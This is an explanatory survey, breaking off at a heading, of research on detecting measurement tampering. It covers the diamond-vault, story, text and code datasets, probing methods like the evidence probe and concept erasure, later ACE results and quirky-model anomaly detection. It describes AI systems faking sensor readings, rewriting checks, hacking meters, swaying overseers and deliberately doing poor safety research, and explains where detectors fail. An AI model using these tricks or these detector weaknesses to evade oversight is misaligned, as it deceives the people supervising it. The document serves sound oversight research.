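- In the trusted set, every measurement matches the outcome, so *m*₁ = … = *m*ₖ = *y*. These are easy cases that people understand well.
- In the untrusted set, which is larger and more varied, some measurements are wrong, and the person building the detector doesn't know which.

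The detector must distinguish real positives from fake positives in the untrusted set. A fake positive is an example whose measurements are all good even though the outcome did not occur.

Developers might get data like this by first training an AI to imitate people, whose actions they can follow, and then rewarding it for results until its actions become hard to understand. The imitation stage would supply the trusted set, and the reward stage the untrusted one. Roger and colleagues skip this training and build the tampering into their datasets themselves, so none of it comes from an AI optimizing for reward.

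They first train a measurement predictor on *x*, hoping that a detector can find the outcome in the predictor's activations. But "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are good" are either both true or both false in every trusted example. ARC's two reporters pose the same problem. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call this a complete spurious correlation in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Most research on misleading correlations assumes at least a few labelled examples that break them. The untrusted set contains such examples, but they are unlabelled.

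Flagging unusual inputs would not help, because the real positives in the untrusted set are unusual too.

The benchmark's main score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones, which Roger and colleagues call the Real vs Fake AUROC. They calculate it on separate examples, for which they do use the outcome labels. The score leaves out cases where the outcome was good but some measurement was bad, and they defend this with the example of an AI that writes code. Developers end up with bugs if they reward wrong code because it looks right, but if they fail to reward correct code because it looks wrong, the AI merely learns to write code that is correct and also looks correct.

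### Why nobody labels the tampering or simply asks the model

A few labelled fake positives would make the task much easier. But developers would need further evidence to label them, such as a person's judgement, and Roger and colleagues want methods that still work when the tampering would fool that person too. Developers could also stage tampering themselves, but they may be unable to stage a convincing example in a situation they understand well enough to be sure of the outcome. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments are weaker for partial tampering, which corrupts only some of the measurements. They leave partial tampering out of the trusted set mostly for simplicity.

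The setup assumes that the untrusted set contains plenty of tampering. This would be unacceptable if a single successful case could cause a disaster, but the main aim is to stop training from repeatedly rewarding tampering, and developers can tolerate some early failures for that purpose.

Asking a capable chat model would work on at least some of these datasets, since the outcome labels in one of them are GPT-4's answers. Roger and colleagues are more worried about future models that can extract more from *x* than any person can. Language models learn from text written by people, none of whom answer "is there a diamond?" with superhuman understanding. A model might therefore answer with what people would believe, like the human simulator in the vault example. To simulate this situation, the benchmark trains small models on the measurements, so that they learn some things other than by imitating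 people.

It is unclear how soon asking will stop working. In the comments on *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up post by the benchmark's creators, one commenter expected language models to judge fairly well whether an AI had raised its score in a valid way. Another gave the example of a future AI that designs useful proteins by trial and error, when people may have no idea why the proteins work. The second commenter thought asking might well work even for quite powerful models, but wanted to prepare for cases where it doesn't.

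### The vault in code

The diamond dataset turns ARC's vault into short Python programs. Each program creates a vault, a list containing one diamond. A protector and then a robber run some code, and the outcome is good if a diamond is still in the list at the end. The three measurements, all of which a real diamond passes, check whether the shiniest item has a shine of 5, whether the hardest item has a hardness of 5, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

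Two of the paper's examples show how similar a real and a fake positive can look. The robber's code is the same in both and takes the last item in the list:

| | Real positive | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Protector | Adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list | Puts a hard rock at the front, and rewrites the shine check and the printed description |
| Robber takes | The glass | The diamond |
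| Left in the vault | The diamond | The rock |
| Shine of 5 | From the diamond | From the rewritten check, which always returns 5 |
| Hardness of 5 | From the diamond | From the rock |
| "Diamond" in the description | From the diamond | From the rewritten description, which always lists one |

Roger and colleagues wrote 105 templates for such actions. The 29 easy ones never produce good measurements without a diamond, and the trusted set uses only these. The untrusted set also uses the 76 hard ones. Each program combines one to four protector actions with three to five robber actions. The dataset has eight versions, each leaving out a random quarter of the hard actions, which helps show whether a result depends on particular tricks.

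The training data for each version has 5,000 trusted examples, half with the diamond and half without. The 20,000 untrusted examples break down as follows:

- 40% (8,000) are real positives.
- 10% (2,000) are fake positives.
- 35% (7,000) have three bad measurements.
- 15% (3,000) have a mixture of good and bad measurements, split equally among the six possible mixtures.

Someone who trusted every set of three good measurements would therefore be right 80% of the time. Fake positives are much more common in the test data, at 40%, because the score depends on them.

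The test data also leaves out cases where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been good even if the diamond were gone, as when the AI loops the tape while guarding the diamond. A detector of missing diamonds should pass such a case, while a detector of tampering should flag it. Developers could use either detector to remove the incentive to tamper, so Roger and colleagues don't penalise a method for being one rather than the other. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means that a high score doesn't show whether a detector has learned to detect missing diamonds or tampering.

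### Stories, edited texts and programs

GPT-4 wrote the generated stories, in which an AI has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. Each story stops after the AI describes its plan. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, calling the bank and examining the transactions. The outcome is GPT-4's prediction of whether the account would really contain the money.

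Roger and colleagues made this dataset difficult on purpose. The trusted stories all use very simple English, while many of the untrusted ones describe an AI that makes real money by hacking, identity theft or forgery. A detector that relied only on criminal-sounding words would flag these stories as tampering too. In some stories, a group of hackers tries to convince the auditor that the AI has failed, whether or not it has. Of the four datasets, this one is the closest to judging an AI's plans, but both its measurements and its outcomes are one model's judgments, which might be wrong.

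Each example in the text properties dataset has a passage of text and a list of conditions, with edits that a language model should make to the passage if a condition holds. The outcome is whether the last condition holds. If it does, the model adds joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The three measurements are GPT-4's answers to whether the edited passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference.

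One fake positive starts from a patent for an engine. The last condition, that the passage contains an example, is false. But the passage's technical tone triggers happy anticipation, its scientific language triggers a discussion of prediction markets, and its niche topic triggers a reference to an action film. All three answers are therefore yes for the wrong reasons. Roger and colleagues chose this design because the three false signals have separate causes, as they might in real tampering. They call the dataset very artificial and convoluted, and admit that they had trouble explaining part of its motivation in person.

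In the function correctness dataset, *x* contains a programming problem, a function meant to solve it, and five to ten tests. The measurements are the test results, and the outcome is whether the function is correct. A simple fake positive is a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 but would fail on 1 + 2. The trusted set contains only functions of four lines or fewer and leaves out any that are wrong but pass some tests.

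This dataset is the closest to a problem that programmers already have, though it unrealistically shows the predictor the tests in advance, because predicting their results would otherwise be too hard. Even so, a model with 16 billion parameters struggled to learn from problems written by people, so most of the data comes from easier problems written by an AI.

The table gives the real and fake positives in the untrusted set as shares of all the training data, so the vault's 40% and 10% become 32% and 8%. The last column shows how well the predictor ranks good measurements above bad ones.

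| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted | Real positives | Fake positives | Predictor's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 | 20% | 32% | 8% | 0.97 |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 11% | 16% | 13% | 0.92 |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 20% | 2% | 0.84 |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 10% | 36% | 4.5% | 0.77 |

The last column matters because a detector can only find information that the predictor has computed. If the predictor often gets the test results wrong, it may also lack information about whether the function is correct, and a low detection score then reveals little about the detection method. Another weakness of the text properties data is that only about 100 of its training examples, or 2%, are fake positives.

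### Two properties that might give tampering away

Roger and colleagues think tampering should be easier to detect than an arbitrary fact that a model knows and people do not. Both of their reasons draw on ARC's work and require measurements that contain more information than a single yes or no. One detailed measurement, such as a video, could be enough.

One reason is that failed tampering may leave evidence. Suppose the protector in the fake positive above forgets to add the rock. The robber takes the diamond and the vault is empty, but the rewritten code still reports a shine of 5 and a diamond in the description, so only the hardness check fails. When an honest protector loses the diamond, all three checks fail. A mix of passed and failed checks is therefore a sign of tampering, and a detector might learn from failed attempts what successful ones look like.

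This depends on how the world works and also on the predictor that the detector examines, which would have to represent failed and successful tampering in similar ways. Roger and colleagues do not know whether the idea is fully coherent, and some tampering might leave no evidence even when it fails. Like ARC's proposed tests, the idea has trouble with an AI that defends the sensors.

The other reason is ARC's idea that faked measurements agree, but not for the normal reason. Roger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robot, Rob, who understands exactly how the predictor handles trusted examples and knows nothing else. Rob sees how the predictor arrived at one measurement and has to deduce the others. In the real positive above, the shine of 5 comes from a diamond in the list, and Rob knows that diamonds are also hard and appear in the description. In the fake positive, it comes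 from a rewritten check, which implies nothing about hardness, so Rob cannot deduce the other measurements.

Rob can only succeed if the predictor first computes whether the diamond is there and then uses the result for all three measurements. If it predicts each measurement separately, or processes untrusted examples in an entirely different way, there is no shared step for Rob to find. No simple test can confirm that a predictor has such a step. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the predictor did almost as well as before, which they take as a hint that it relies mostly on patterns in the data that require no knowledge of Python. Such a predictor might still compute whether the diamond is there, but the result gives some reason to doubt that it does.

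Roger and colleagues judge that the vault and the stories have both properties to a reasonable extent. Failed tampering is more realistic in the stories, where an AI is in some sense trying to mislead the auditor. The edited texts probably have only the shared cause, because their measurements often disagree by chance. In the function dataset, mixed results are not a sign of tampering, because an ordinary bug makes only some tests fail. About 46,000 of its training examples have such results. The dataset may also lack the shared cause, because a predictor could check only the lines of code that each test uses, without considering whether the whole function is correct.

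A capable AI might also tamper only when it is sure to succeed, leaving no failed attempts to learn from. Daniels and colleagues suggest that their method could help in that case. It ignores the measurements in the untrusted set and trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted examples but disagree on some untrusted ones. They hope that one will predict the measurements and the other the actual outcome.

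### Weak supervisors and strong models

Tampering detection is part of the larger problem of supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues expect that people will be able to supervise superhuman models only weakly. As an analogy, they use a weak model to supervise a stronger one and test whether the strong model can learn to do better than the labels it receives.

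The follow-up post by the benchmark's creators describes tampering detection as a special case in which the weak supervisor's measurements would be enough to establish the outcome if nobody tampered with them, so honest mistakes by the supervisor are not a concern. Both kinds of experiment hide the correct labels from the method under test and use them only to grade it.

A comment in *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform*, a collection of short posts by the lead author of the paper on spurious correlations, distinguishes two problems. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the supervisor labels everything but is sometimes wrong, while in easy-to-hard generalisation, the supervisor is always right but labels only the easy cases. The tampering benchmark combines the two, since its measurements are always right in the trusted set and sometimes wrong in the untrusted set.

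Burns and colleagues found that training the strong model to be confident, as well as to match the weak labels, sometimes improved its accuracy. This could work if the truth is more prominent inside the model than the supervisor's mistakes. The benchmark's creators doubt this holds for models trained on human writing or on measurements that are often false, because human beliefs may be more prominent in them than the truth. They think tampering detection is considerably more likely to succeed because it can use the two properties above.

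They also say its main weakness is that they have not found a definition of measurement tampering precise enough to settle whether a given dataset has the right structure. Their methods did worse on the edited texts and the functions, and without such a definition they cannot tell whether the methods have a real flaw or those datasets are too unlike real tampering.

### Whether the benchmark covers the cases that matter

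Daniels, the PhD student who wrote those short posts, praised the benchmark in a later review for letting researchers compare methods from separate fields. But he found the line between measurement tampering and other ways of gaming a specification too unclear. According to an appendix to the paper, the same theft from the vault could count as either. An AI that fakes the appearance of a diamond has gamed the written rule if the rule rewards that appearance, but has tampered with the process that applies the rule if the rule rewards an actual diamond. Daniels could not see what then distinguishes tampering from gaming in general, or in what sense the measurements are robust.

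Roger and colleagues answer this by reserving the term for cases where the measurements are so robust that they could not all fail by chance, so fooling them all takes something like intention. This criterion is reasonable, but it excludes one of their own datasets. In that dataset, the function that doubles its first number passes both tests because the tests are weak, and nobody has interfered with them. Daniels's criticism is therefore fair for the functions but less so for the vault, where three separate tricks had to work together.

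Daniels also questions how important tampering detection is. Roger and colleagues argue that it would let people reliably learn about nearly all the concrete outcomes they care about, provided robust measurements exist. Daniels thinks such measurements cannot exist for most of the important tasks that people will want advanced AI to do.

Roger and colleagues' best example is an AI that runs a power plant. It might buy and resell electricity instead of generating any, or hack the meters. Both failures are concrete and happen quickly, and people can check for them in several ways. A plant that generates electricity also uses fuel, heats its cooling water and sends current down a line, so the AI would have to fake all of these consistently. They argue that for many tasks, cheap measurements of short-term results would be enough to prevent most failures, as long as no single failure is catastrophic.

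Roger and colleagues accept that this approach leaves gaps. The measurements have to arrive soon enough to be useful in training, perhaps within a week. They also have to concern things that people clearly understand, and some will be expensive. The approach fails in one example they give, where an AI has good intuitions about how to make AI systems safe but cannot explain them, and people can recognise good research only once the whole problem is solved. Even perfect tampering detection would not reveal that this AI was deliberately doing poor work, because there is no measurement of good work to tamper with.

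The disagreement is mostly about how many important tasks resemble the power plant. Daniels seems right about research, strategy and advice, where people often cannot say what a good short-term result would be, while Roger and colleagues seem right about factories, servers and bank accounts. Daniels still considers measurement tampering an important problem and the benchmark a useful test for other methods of supervising AI.

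In his short posts, he also asks whether human feedback counts as a robust measurement. Tampering detection has fewer uses if it doesn't, but the two properties may no longer hold if it does. One person replied that the overseer could be given predictions of anything people could later observe, including the results of any tests they might run, and look for contradictions. This would help with a hidden theft, but it is less clear that it would help when the AI is influencing the overseer's own judgement. Two people who rate the same advice often disagree for innocent reasons, so their disagreement is weak evidence of tampering, much as a failed test is in the function dataset.

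## Detection methods that read a predictor's internal signals, and their results

In 2023, Roger and colleagues tried seven ways of turning a measurement predictor into a tampering detector, none of which uses outcome labels in training. They used language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards.

All seven methods read the model's activations at the end of the text, where the model predicts whether every measurement is good. Roger and colleagues thought that if the model represents the outcome anywhere, it is most likely to do so there.

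The methods also share a loss, binary cross-entropy, which training tries to make small. If a model gives probability *p* to the answer "yes", and *t* is 1 when "yes" is correct and 0 when it isn't, the loss is

*L*(*p*, *t*) = −*t* ln *p* − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *p*)

When the correct answer is "yes", a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The methods differ in which weights they train, which examples they average the loss over, and which question the model has to answer. In the table, "mixed" examples have some good measurements and some bad ones.

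| Method | What it trains | Examples | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted fine-tuning | Whole model | Trusted | Are all measurements good? |
| Measurement fine-tuning | Whole model | Trusted and untrusted | Is each measurement good? Are all of them? |
| Trusted probe | Probe only | Trusted | Are all measurements good? |
| Evidence probe | Probe only | Trusted, and mixed untrusted | Do the measurements agree? |
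| Dirtiness probe | Probe only | All-good examples from both sets | Is the example trusted? |
| Concept erasure | Probe only, after removing one direction from the activations | Trusted | Are all measurements good? |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Whole model | Trusted and untrusted | Is each measurement good? Are all of them? (The last question skips all-good untrusted examples.) |

### Two simple baselines

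Trusted fine-tuning trains a language model only on cases that people understand. The measurements always match the outcome in these cases, so the model can fit the labels by learning either one. The method works if the outcome is easier to compute than the measurements and the untrusted examples aren't too different from the trusted ones. The outcome could be easier to compute in the vault, where checking whether a diamond is left in the list might be simpler than working out three separate checks.

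Measurement fine-tuning trains on the whole dataset and produces the measurement predictor that most of the other methods start from. It detects tampering using the predicted probability that all the measurements are good. A perfect predictor would be useless here, because it would give real and fake positives the same probability of 1. The method needs a predictor that assigns fakes a lower probability. For example, it might give 0.99 to a case where nobody touched the diamond and 0.9 to a case where three tricks must all work to fake the measurements.

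### Probes on a frozen predictor

The probing methods train a new linear probe on the predictor's activations without changing its weights. The simplest, the trusted probe, is based on the assumption that the predictor represents the outcome somewhere and that a probe trained on trusted examples will pick it up. But the activations certainly represent whether all the measurements are good, since Roger and colleagues trained the predictor to predict that. A probe that reads this signal instead of the outcome fits the trusted set just as well.

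The evidence probe, which Christiano helped design, looks for the traces of failed tampering described in the previous section. In the vault data, it learns to separate 5,000 trusted programs from 3,000 mixed ones. It isn't trained on untrusted examples with three good measurements, the kind it must later classify, so it works only if the predictor represents complete tampering in much the same way as partial tampering.

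Roger and colleagues also varied this probe's training data. Adding untrusted examples with all-bad measurements, labeled as cases without tampering, made little difference on the vault but worked less well on the stories. Adding untrusted examples with all-good measurements failed, perhaps because this labels every fake positive as clean. Training the whole model on this task instead of a probe gave worse results on the vault and the edited texts.

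The dirtiness probe learns to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones, using only examples whose measurements are all good. It relies on fake positives being stranger than real ones. Real positives in the untrusted set are also labeled "untrusted", so the probe is useful only to the extent that it misclassifies some of them as trusted.

Some invented proportions show how this can work. The vault's training data has 2,500 trusted positives, 8,000 untrusted real positives and 2,000 fake positives. Suppose the predictor has some sign of ordinary processing that appears in all the trusted positives, half of the untrusted real ones and 5% of the fakes. Of the 6,600 examples with the sign, 2,500 are trusted, so the probe gives them a score of about 0.38 and the rest a score of 0. In a random pair of one untrusted real positive and one fake, the real one scores higher 47.5% of the time, the fake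 scores higher 2.5% of the time and the other half are ties, so the AUROC is about 0.73. Getting better at the training task can make the probe a worse detector. If it perfectly separated trusted from untrusted examples, the untrusted real positives and the fakes would all score 0 and the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

### Erasing what the measurements show

Probing after concept erasure (PACE) is meant to keep the probe from relying on whether the measurements are good. That information cannot help separate real positives from fake ones, because both have good measurements. PACE removes it from the activations and then trains a probe on the trusted set.

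It starts by averaging the activations of untrusted examples whose measurements are all good, and subtracting the average for the other untrusted examples. Call this difference *d*. It then removes from each example's activations *z* whatever lies along *d*:

π(*z*) = *z* − (*z*·*d* / *d*·*d*) *d*

Here *z*·*d* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Afterwards the two untrusted averages are equal, so no linear probe can use a difference between them.

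In a simple example, the predictor has only two activations. The first represents whether the measurements will be good, and the second represents whether the diamond is there. Trusted examples lie at (1, 1) when the diamond is there and at (−1, −1) when it isn't. Of the untrusted examples with good measurements, four-fifths are real positives at (1, 1) and one-fifth are fakes at (1, −1), the same proportions as in the vault data. The other untrusted examples lie at (−1, −1).

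Before any erasure, a probe with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ fits the trusted set whenever *w*₁ + *w*₂ is positive. It scores a real positive at *w*₁ + *w*₂ and a fake at *w*₁ − *w*₂, so it ranks them correctly only if *w*₂ is positive, which the trusted labels do not guarantee. Weights of 1 and 0 produce a tie, and weights of 1 and −0.5 score the fake at 1.5 and the real positive at 0.5. Training that starts from zero would give the two numbers equal weights, which happen to produce the right ranking.

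For the erasure, the good untrusted examples average

0.8 × (1, 1) + 0.2 × (1, −1) = (1, 0.6)

and subtracting (−1, −1) gives *d* = (2, 1.6), with *d*·*d* = 6.56. A real positive has *z*·*d* = 3.6, so π moves it to (1, 1) − 0.549 × (2, 1.6), or about (−0.10, 0.12). The other points move as follows:

| Example | Before | Score with equal weights | After erasure | Position along the remaining line |
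|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | (1, 1) | 2 | (−0.10, 0.12) | 0.16 |
| Fake positive | (1, −1) | 0 | (0.88, −1.10) | −1.41 |
| All measurements bad | (−1, −1) | −2 | (0.10, −0.12) | −0.16 |

After the erasure, all the points lie on one line, so the probe has only one signal to use. The trusted labels are needed only to determine which end of the line is good, and the fake positives lie far out at the other end. Relative to the gap between the two trusted groups, the gap between real and fake positives grew from half as wide to five times as wide.

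Without noise, the ranking was already right with equal weights, so erasure only widened the gap. The benefit is clearer with noise. Suppose both numbers vary independently around these points in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for the measurement number and 1 for the diamond number. The measurement number could easily be the less noisy one, because training rewards the predictor for representing the measurements clearly. The probe that best separates the trusted groups then gives the measurement number 16 times as much weight as the diamond number, and erasure raises its AUROC for real against fake positives from 0.63 to 0.92.

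Noise can also cause the probe to learn the wrong direction, because erasure leaves the averages of the two trusted groups only about 0.4 standard deviations apart. With ten trusted examples of each kind, the chance of this is roughly one in five, and the probe would then rank most fakes above real positives. It would almost certainly still find the right direction with 2,500 of each, as in the vault.

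How well concept erasure works also depends on the share of fakes. If a fraction *f* of the good untrusted examples are fake, the gap between the trusted groups after erasure is *f* times the gap between real and fake positives. With no fakes, this gap is zero and the probe has nothing to learn from. This fits the results on the vault data, where Roger and colleagues varied the mixture. The evidence and dirtiness probes stayed accurate throughout, but concept erasure beat them when fakes were common relative to real positives.

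They also tried erasing a different direction, the one that a linear classifier uses to predict whether the measurements are all good. In the example without noise, a classifier with the widest possible margin would use only the first number, so erasing that number would leave just the diamond number, which is ideal. But this method did not work on the real activations. Information about the measurements is probably spread across many directions in a real model, which the two-number example is too simple to capture.

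### Exclusion fine-tuning

Exclusion fine-tuning makes a guess about how the predictor works inside. Suppose it computes whether the diamond is there (*D*) and looks for a separate trick against each check (*c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃). It then predicts that a check will pass if there is a diamond or a trick:

*mᵢ* = *D* or *cᵢ*

In the fake positive from the vault, *D* is false, but the rock and the two rewritten checks make *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ true. In a trusted example there are no tricks, so the three measurements match *D*.

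The method keeps training the model to predict each measurement separately on every example. It also trains the model to predict whether all the measurements are good, but leaves out the untrusted examples where they are. The model is therefore no longer trained to connect the three tricks to this final prediction, while the trusted set still trains it to connect *D* to it. Roger and colleagues start from the finished predictor, which has already learned from the fakes, so the method relies on the unwanted connection fading.

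Their paper is inconsistent about which examples the method excludes. A passage in the main text says it excludes untrusted examples with a bad measurement, but an appendix says it excludes untrusted examples whose measurements are all good. Only the appendix version fits the reasoning, because the fakes are among the all-good examples.

The method fails if the predictor reaches its final prediction by checking whether *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are all true. This rule gives the right answer on every trusted example, so further training doesn't penalize it, but fake positives also satisfy it.

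Exclusion fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.89 on the vault, but probably not for the intended reason. Roger and colleagues got 0.90 when they dropped the good untrusted examples from training without using them to predict the separate measurements. A simpler explanation is that the model learns from the remaining data to give low scores to mixed examples, many of which involve partial tampering. If so, the method works much like the evidence probe.

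### Scores on the four datasets

Roger and colleagues compared their methods with two upper limits, a probe and a whole model, both of which they trained on the true outcome labels. The probe shows how much a linear method could extract from the predictor's existing activations. The whole model is a looser limit because it can learn to compute things that the predictor does not.

The second column below gives the predictor's AUROC for whether all the measurements are good. The baselines are trusted fine-tuning and measurement fine-tuning.

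| Dataset | Predictor's AUROC | Methods that beat the baselines (Real vs Fake AUROC, where stated) | Compared with a probe trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | Evidence probe (0.93), dirtiness probe (0.91), concept erasure, exclusion fine-tuning (0.89) | Below it, by at most 0.07 for the evidence probe |
| Generated stories | 0.91 | Evidence probe (0.86), dirtiness probe, concept erasure | Well below a nearly perfect score |
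| Text properties | 0.75 | Evidence probe, dirtiness probe | Well below |
| Function correctness | 0.80 | None | Far below |

The 0.86 for the stories comes from Daniels and colleagues, who quote it from the 2023 work. They quote 0.95 for the evidence probe on the vault, slightly more than the 0.93 in one of the 2023 paper's appendices. The predictor's scores also vary within the 2023 paper, whose appendices give 0.96 for the vault and 0.73 for the functions.

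Roger and colleagues contradict themselves on how close the best methods came to the ceiling. For the vault, they write in their results section that no method comes close to the probe with true labels, but in a summary table they list four that do. The evidence probe's AUROC of 0.93 is close in the sense that the maximum possible is 1, only 0.07 higher. But the probe still misranks about one pair in 14, which is a lot if a probe with true labels misranks hardly any.

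On the stories, the probe with true labels was nearly perfect, while a method scoring 0.86 misranks about one pair in seven. The paper's closing discussion therefore overstates the results when it says that some methods almost match the ceiling.

Trusted probes scored well below 0.5 on the stories, so they ranked most fakes above real positives. Some feature that correlates with success in the simple trusted stories must correlate with tampering in the untrusted ones, much like the weights of 1 and −0.5 in the example above. Reversing the ranking would give a decent detector, but a developer without outcome labels wouldn't know to reverse it, and the same reversal could ruin a good detector on another dataset.

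The scores may also be slightly too high, because Roger and colleagues used the true outcomes to choose which methods to present in the main part of the paper, though not to set the training parameters.

### What makes the best methods fail or hold up

Roger and colleagues made three further versions of the stories. In one, the trusted stories no longer had to be in simple English, and the evidence and dirtiness probes worked reasonably well. In another, easier version, the AI's honest plans rarely sounded criminal and no hackers tried to make the AI look unsuccessful. The probes solved this version completely, as far as the researchers could measure.

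The evidence probe failed on the third version, in which each story came with a note stating whether the auditor's measurements would disagree and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe could then learn whether the auditor would find evidence, instead of whether anyone had tampered. The two match in the mixed examples used to train the probe, but differ when tampering succeeds completely. Such a note is unrealistic, but a capable predictor might well predict without one whether the overseer would notice anything, and its activations would then contain the same misleading signal.

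Training a new model from scratch to recognise evidence of tampering worked much better on this version, with some variants reaching between 0.90 and 0.95. Retraining the whole predictor did no better than the probe. Roger and colleagues suspect that predicting untrusted measurements had already trained the predictor to track whether anyone would find evidence. This would be a problem because the same training is supposed to make the predictor represent the outcome.

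The researchers also tried to improve the evidence probe by recording more evidence. For each of the auditor's inspections, GPT-4 had answered whether the auditor would see clear signs of interference. Some stories have three bad measurements and clear signs of tampering, so these answers identify failed attempts that mixed measurements miss. Adding this evidence made no significant difference.

The methods generalized better on the vault programs. They scored about as well on programs with the hard actions missing from their training data, and on code with random letters in place of Python's keywords. But the unseen actions came from the same list of handwritten templates as the training actions, so this is only modest evidence of how the methods would handle tricks nobody anticipated.

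The predictor's size and training mattered more. The main vault results came from a 350-million-parameter model that had been trained on code. Every method, including the probe with true labels, scored lower with three models of 70 to 410 million parameters that had seen little code. Results also varied widely depending on which actions the dataset left out.

### Why the baselines won on the functions

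On the function correctness data, the two baselines did better than every probing method and exclusion fine-tuning, which surprised Roger and colleagues. They mainly blame the difficulty of the task. The 2-billion-parameter predictor often could not predict which tests a function would pass, and even training on true labels gave low scores. But the probe trained on true labels still did much better than the baselines, so the predictor's activations contained useful information about correctness that the other methods failed to find.

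The evidence probe had the wrong kind of evidence, since mixed test results usually come from ordinary bugs rather than tampering. A probe that recognised bugs would still be useful, because the fake positives are buggy functions too. But every trusted function has at most four lines, and the untrusted ones are longer. The evidence probe compares trusted functions with untrusted ones that have mixed results, so it could do well in training by measuring length, which is little help in judging whether a long function that passes all its tests is correct. The dirtiness probe could do the same.

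Exclusion fine-tuning has no shared step to preserve if the predictor only checks the lines that each test runs.

The way these fakes arise probably also helps measurement fine-tuning. A wrong function passes all its tests only when the tests happen to miss the bug. A predictor that can't tell whether they will miss it often predicts at least one failure, so it gives many fakes a lower probability of passing than it gives correct functions. A stronger predictor could tell that the tests miss the bug, and this advantage would disappear. In the vault, by contrast, a rewritten check always passes, so even a fairly weak predictor can give it a high probability of passing.

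If this is right, the baselines' better results are weak evidence of how they would perform against deliberate tampering. Even so, Roger and colleagues expect their own simple methods to fail seriously in some real cases.

### A later test on the vault and the stories

In 2025, Daniels and colleagues reran the evidence probe on two of the datasets, averaging over eight random seeds. It scored 0.985 on the vault dataset and 0.961 on the stories dataset. The share of misranked pairs fell to 1.5% on the vault and about 4% on the stories, from 5% and 14% in the 2023 figures they quote.

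The researchers suspect that small differences between the predictors, such as random starting weights and the order of the training data, caused the improvement. They do not rule out a more substantial cause, and they warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. A larger model does not explain the improvement, because the predictor they used for the stories had 1 billion parameters instead of 1.4 billion.

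Chance in the choice of test stories is also an unlikely explanation. The original test set had about 108 real positives and 88 fakes, so a score of 0.86 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Roger and colleagues calculated the error bars in the 2023 results for the stories, texts and functions by resampling the test examples, so those error bars reflect only this kind of chance. If retraining the predictor can change a score by 0.1, they are much too narrow, and some of the differences between methods on these three datasets could be due to chance in one training run. The vault results are more reliable because they cover eight versions of the dataset.

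Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE, their method of training two classifiers that agree on the trusted set and disagree elsewhere. For each unlabelled example, ACE multiplies the probability one classifier assigns to "bad" by the probability the other assigns to "good". It then takes the examples with the highest products and trains both classifiers to disagree more confidently on them. On the tampering data, ACE always pushes the same classifier towards "bad" and the other towards "good", so the first becomes the detector and choosing between them requires no outcome labels.

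The evidence probe was the best method on both the vault and the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the vault and clearly beat the baselines on the stories. DivDis, an earlier method that trains classifiers to make statistically independent predictions, also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE. Neither ACE nor DivDis uses the untrusted measurements, so they may help when there is no failed tampering to learn from.

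However, ACE needs a minimum rate of disagreement. Daniels and colleagues set it at 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives. On other datasets, ACE did poorly when the minimum was higher than the true rate. In the text properties data, fewer than 3% of the untrusted examples are fakes, so a minimum of 10% would force the classifiers to disagree about many examples where the measurements and the outcome match. A developer could choose the minimum based on the classifiers' performance on held-out data, which worked fairly well for images. But the cut-off Daniels and colleagues used to do this relied partly on knowing the right answers.

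## Detecting unusual internal mechanisms in language models

Unlike the evidence probe, ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection does not need to be trained on examples of failed tampering. Researchers have tested simple versions of it on language models that they had given two ways of answering the same question.

### Models that follow a faulty rule for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues created these "quirky" models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learn to answer correctly when the question contains the name Alice, and to follow a rule that is often wrong when it contains the name Bob. For example, Bob's rule for whether a city is in the northern hemisphere is to say yes if the city is east of Greenwich. This rule gives the wrong answer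 for Sydney and New York but the right one for Paris. For Paris, the model therefore says yes for both Alice and Bob but reaches that answer in different ways, much as a real diamond and a looped tape produce the same picture.

The researchers also sorted the questions by difficulty, trained their detectors only on Alice's easiest questions, and tested them on the hardest ones. The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 at picking out correct answers on Bob's hard questions. A probe that followed Bob's rules would have scored 0.53, and one that matched the model's knowledge on Alice's hard questions would have scored 0.87. The best probe therefore closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

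The same paper reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for a simple anomaly detector that had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's without having seen any of Bob's. But every normal question contained the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob. EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiment, later pointed out that a detector could score perfectly by checking which name appeared.

### More names

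Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made this shortcut harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* by using 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the faulty rule. The detector's trusted questions use four of the names that call for correct answers. Its test questions use twelve other names of each kind, so every test name is new to the detector, though not to the model.

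With Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition (addition that keeps only the remainder after division). On many tasks they made it much worse. EleutherAI also retested the method that had scored 0.95, and it did significantly worse with varied names, even though a good probe should ignore the name. The earlier score therefore partly measured how easily a detector can spot one unfamiliar word. An AI that loops the vault's footage does not label its plans with a fixed word, so high scores on any test with a fixed trigger deserve similar suspicion.

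### Mahalanobis distance

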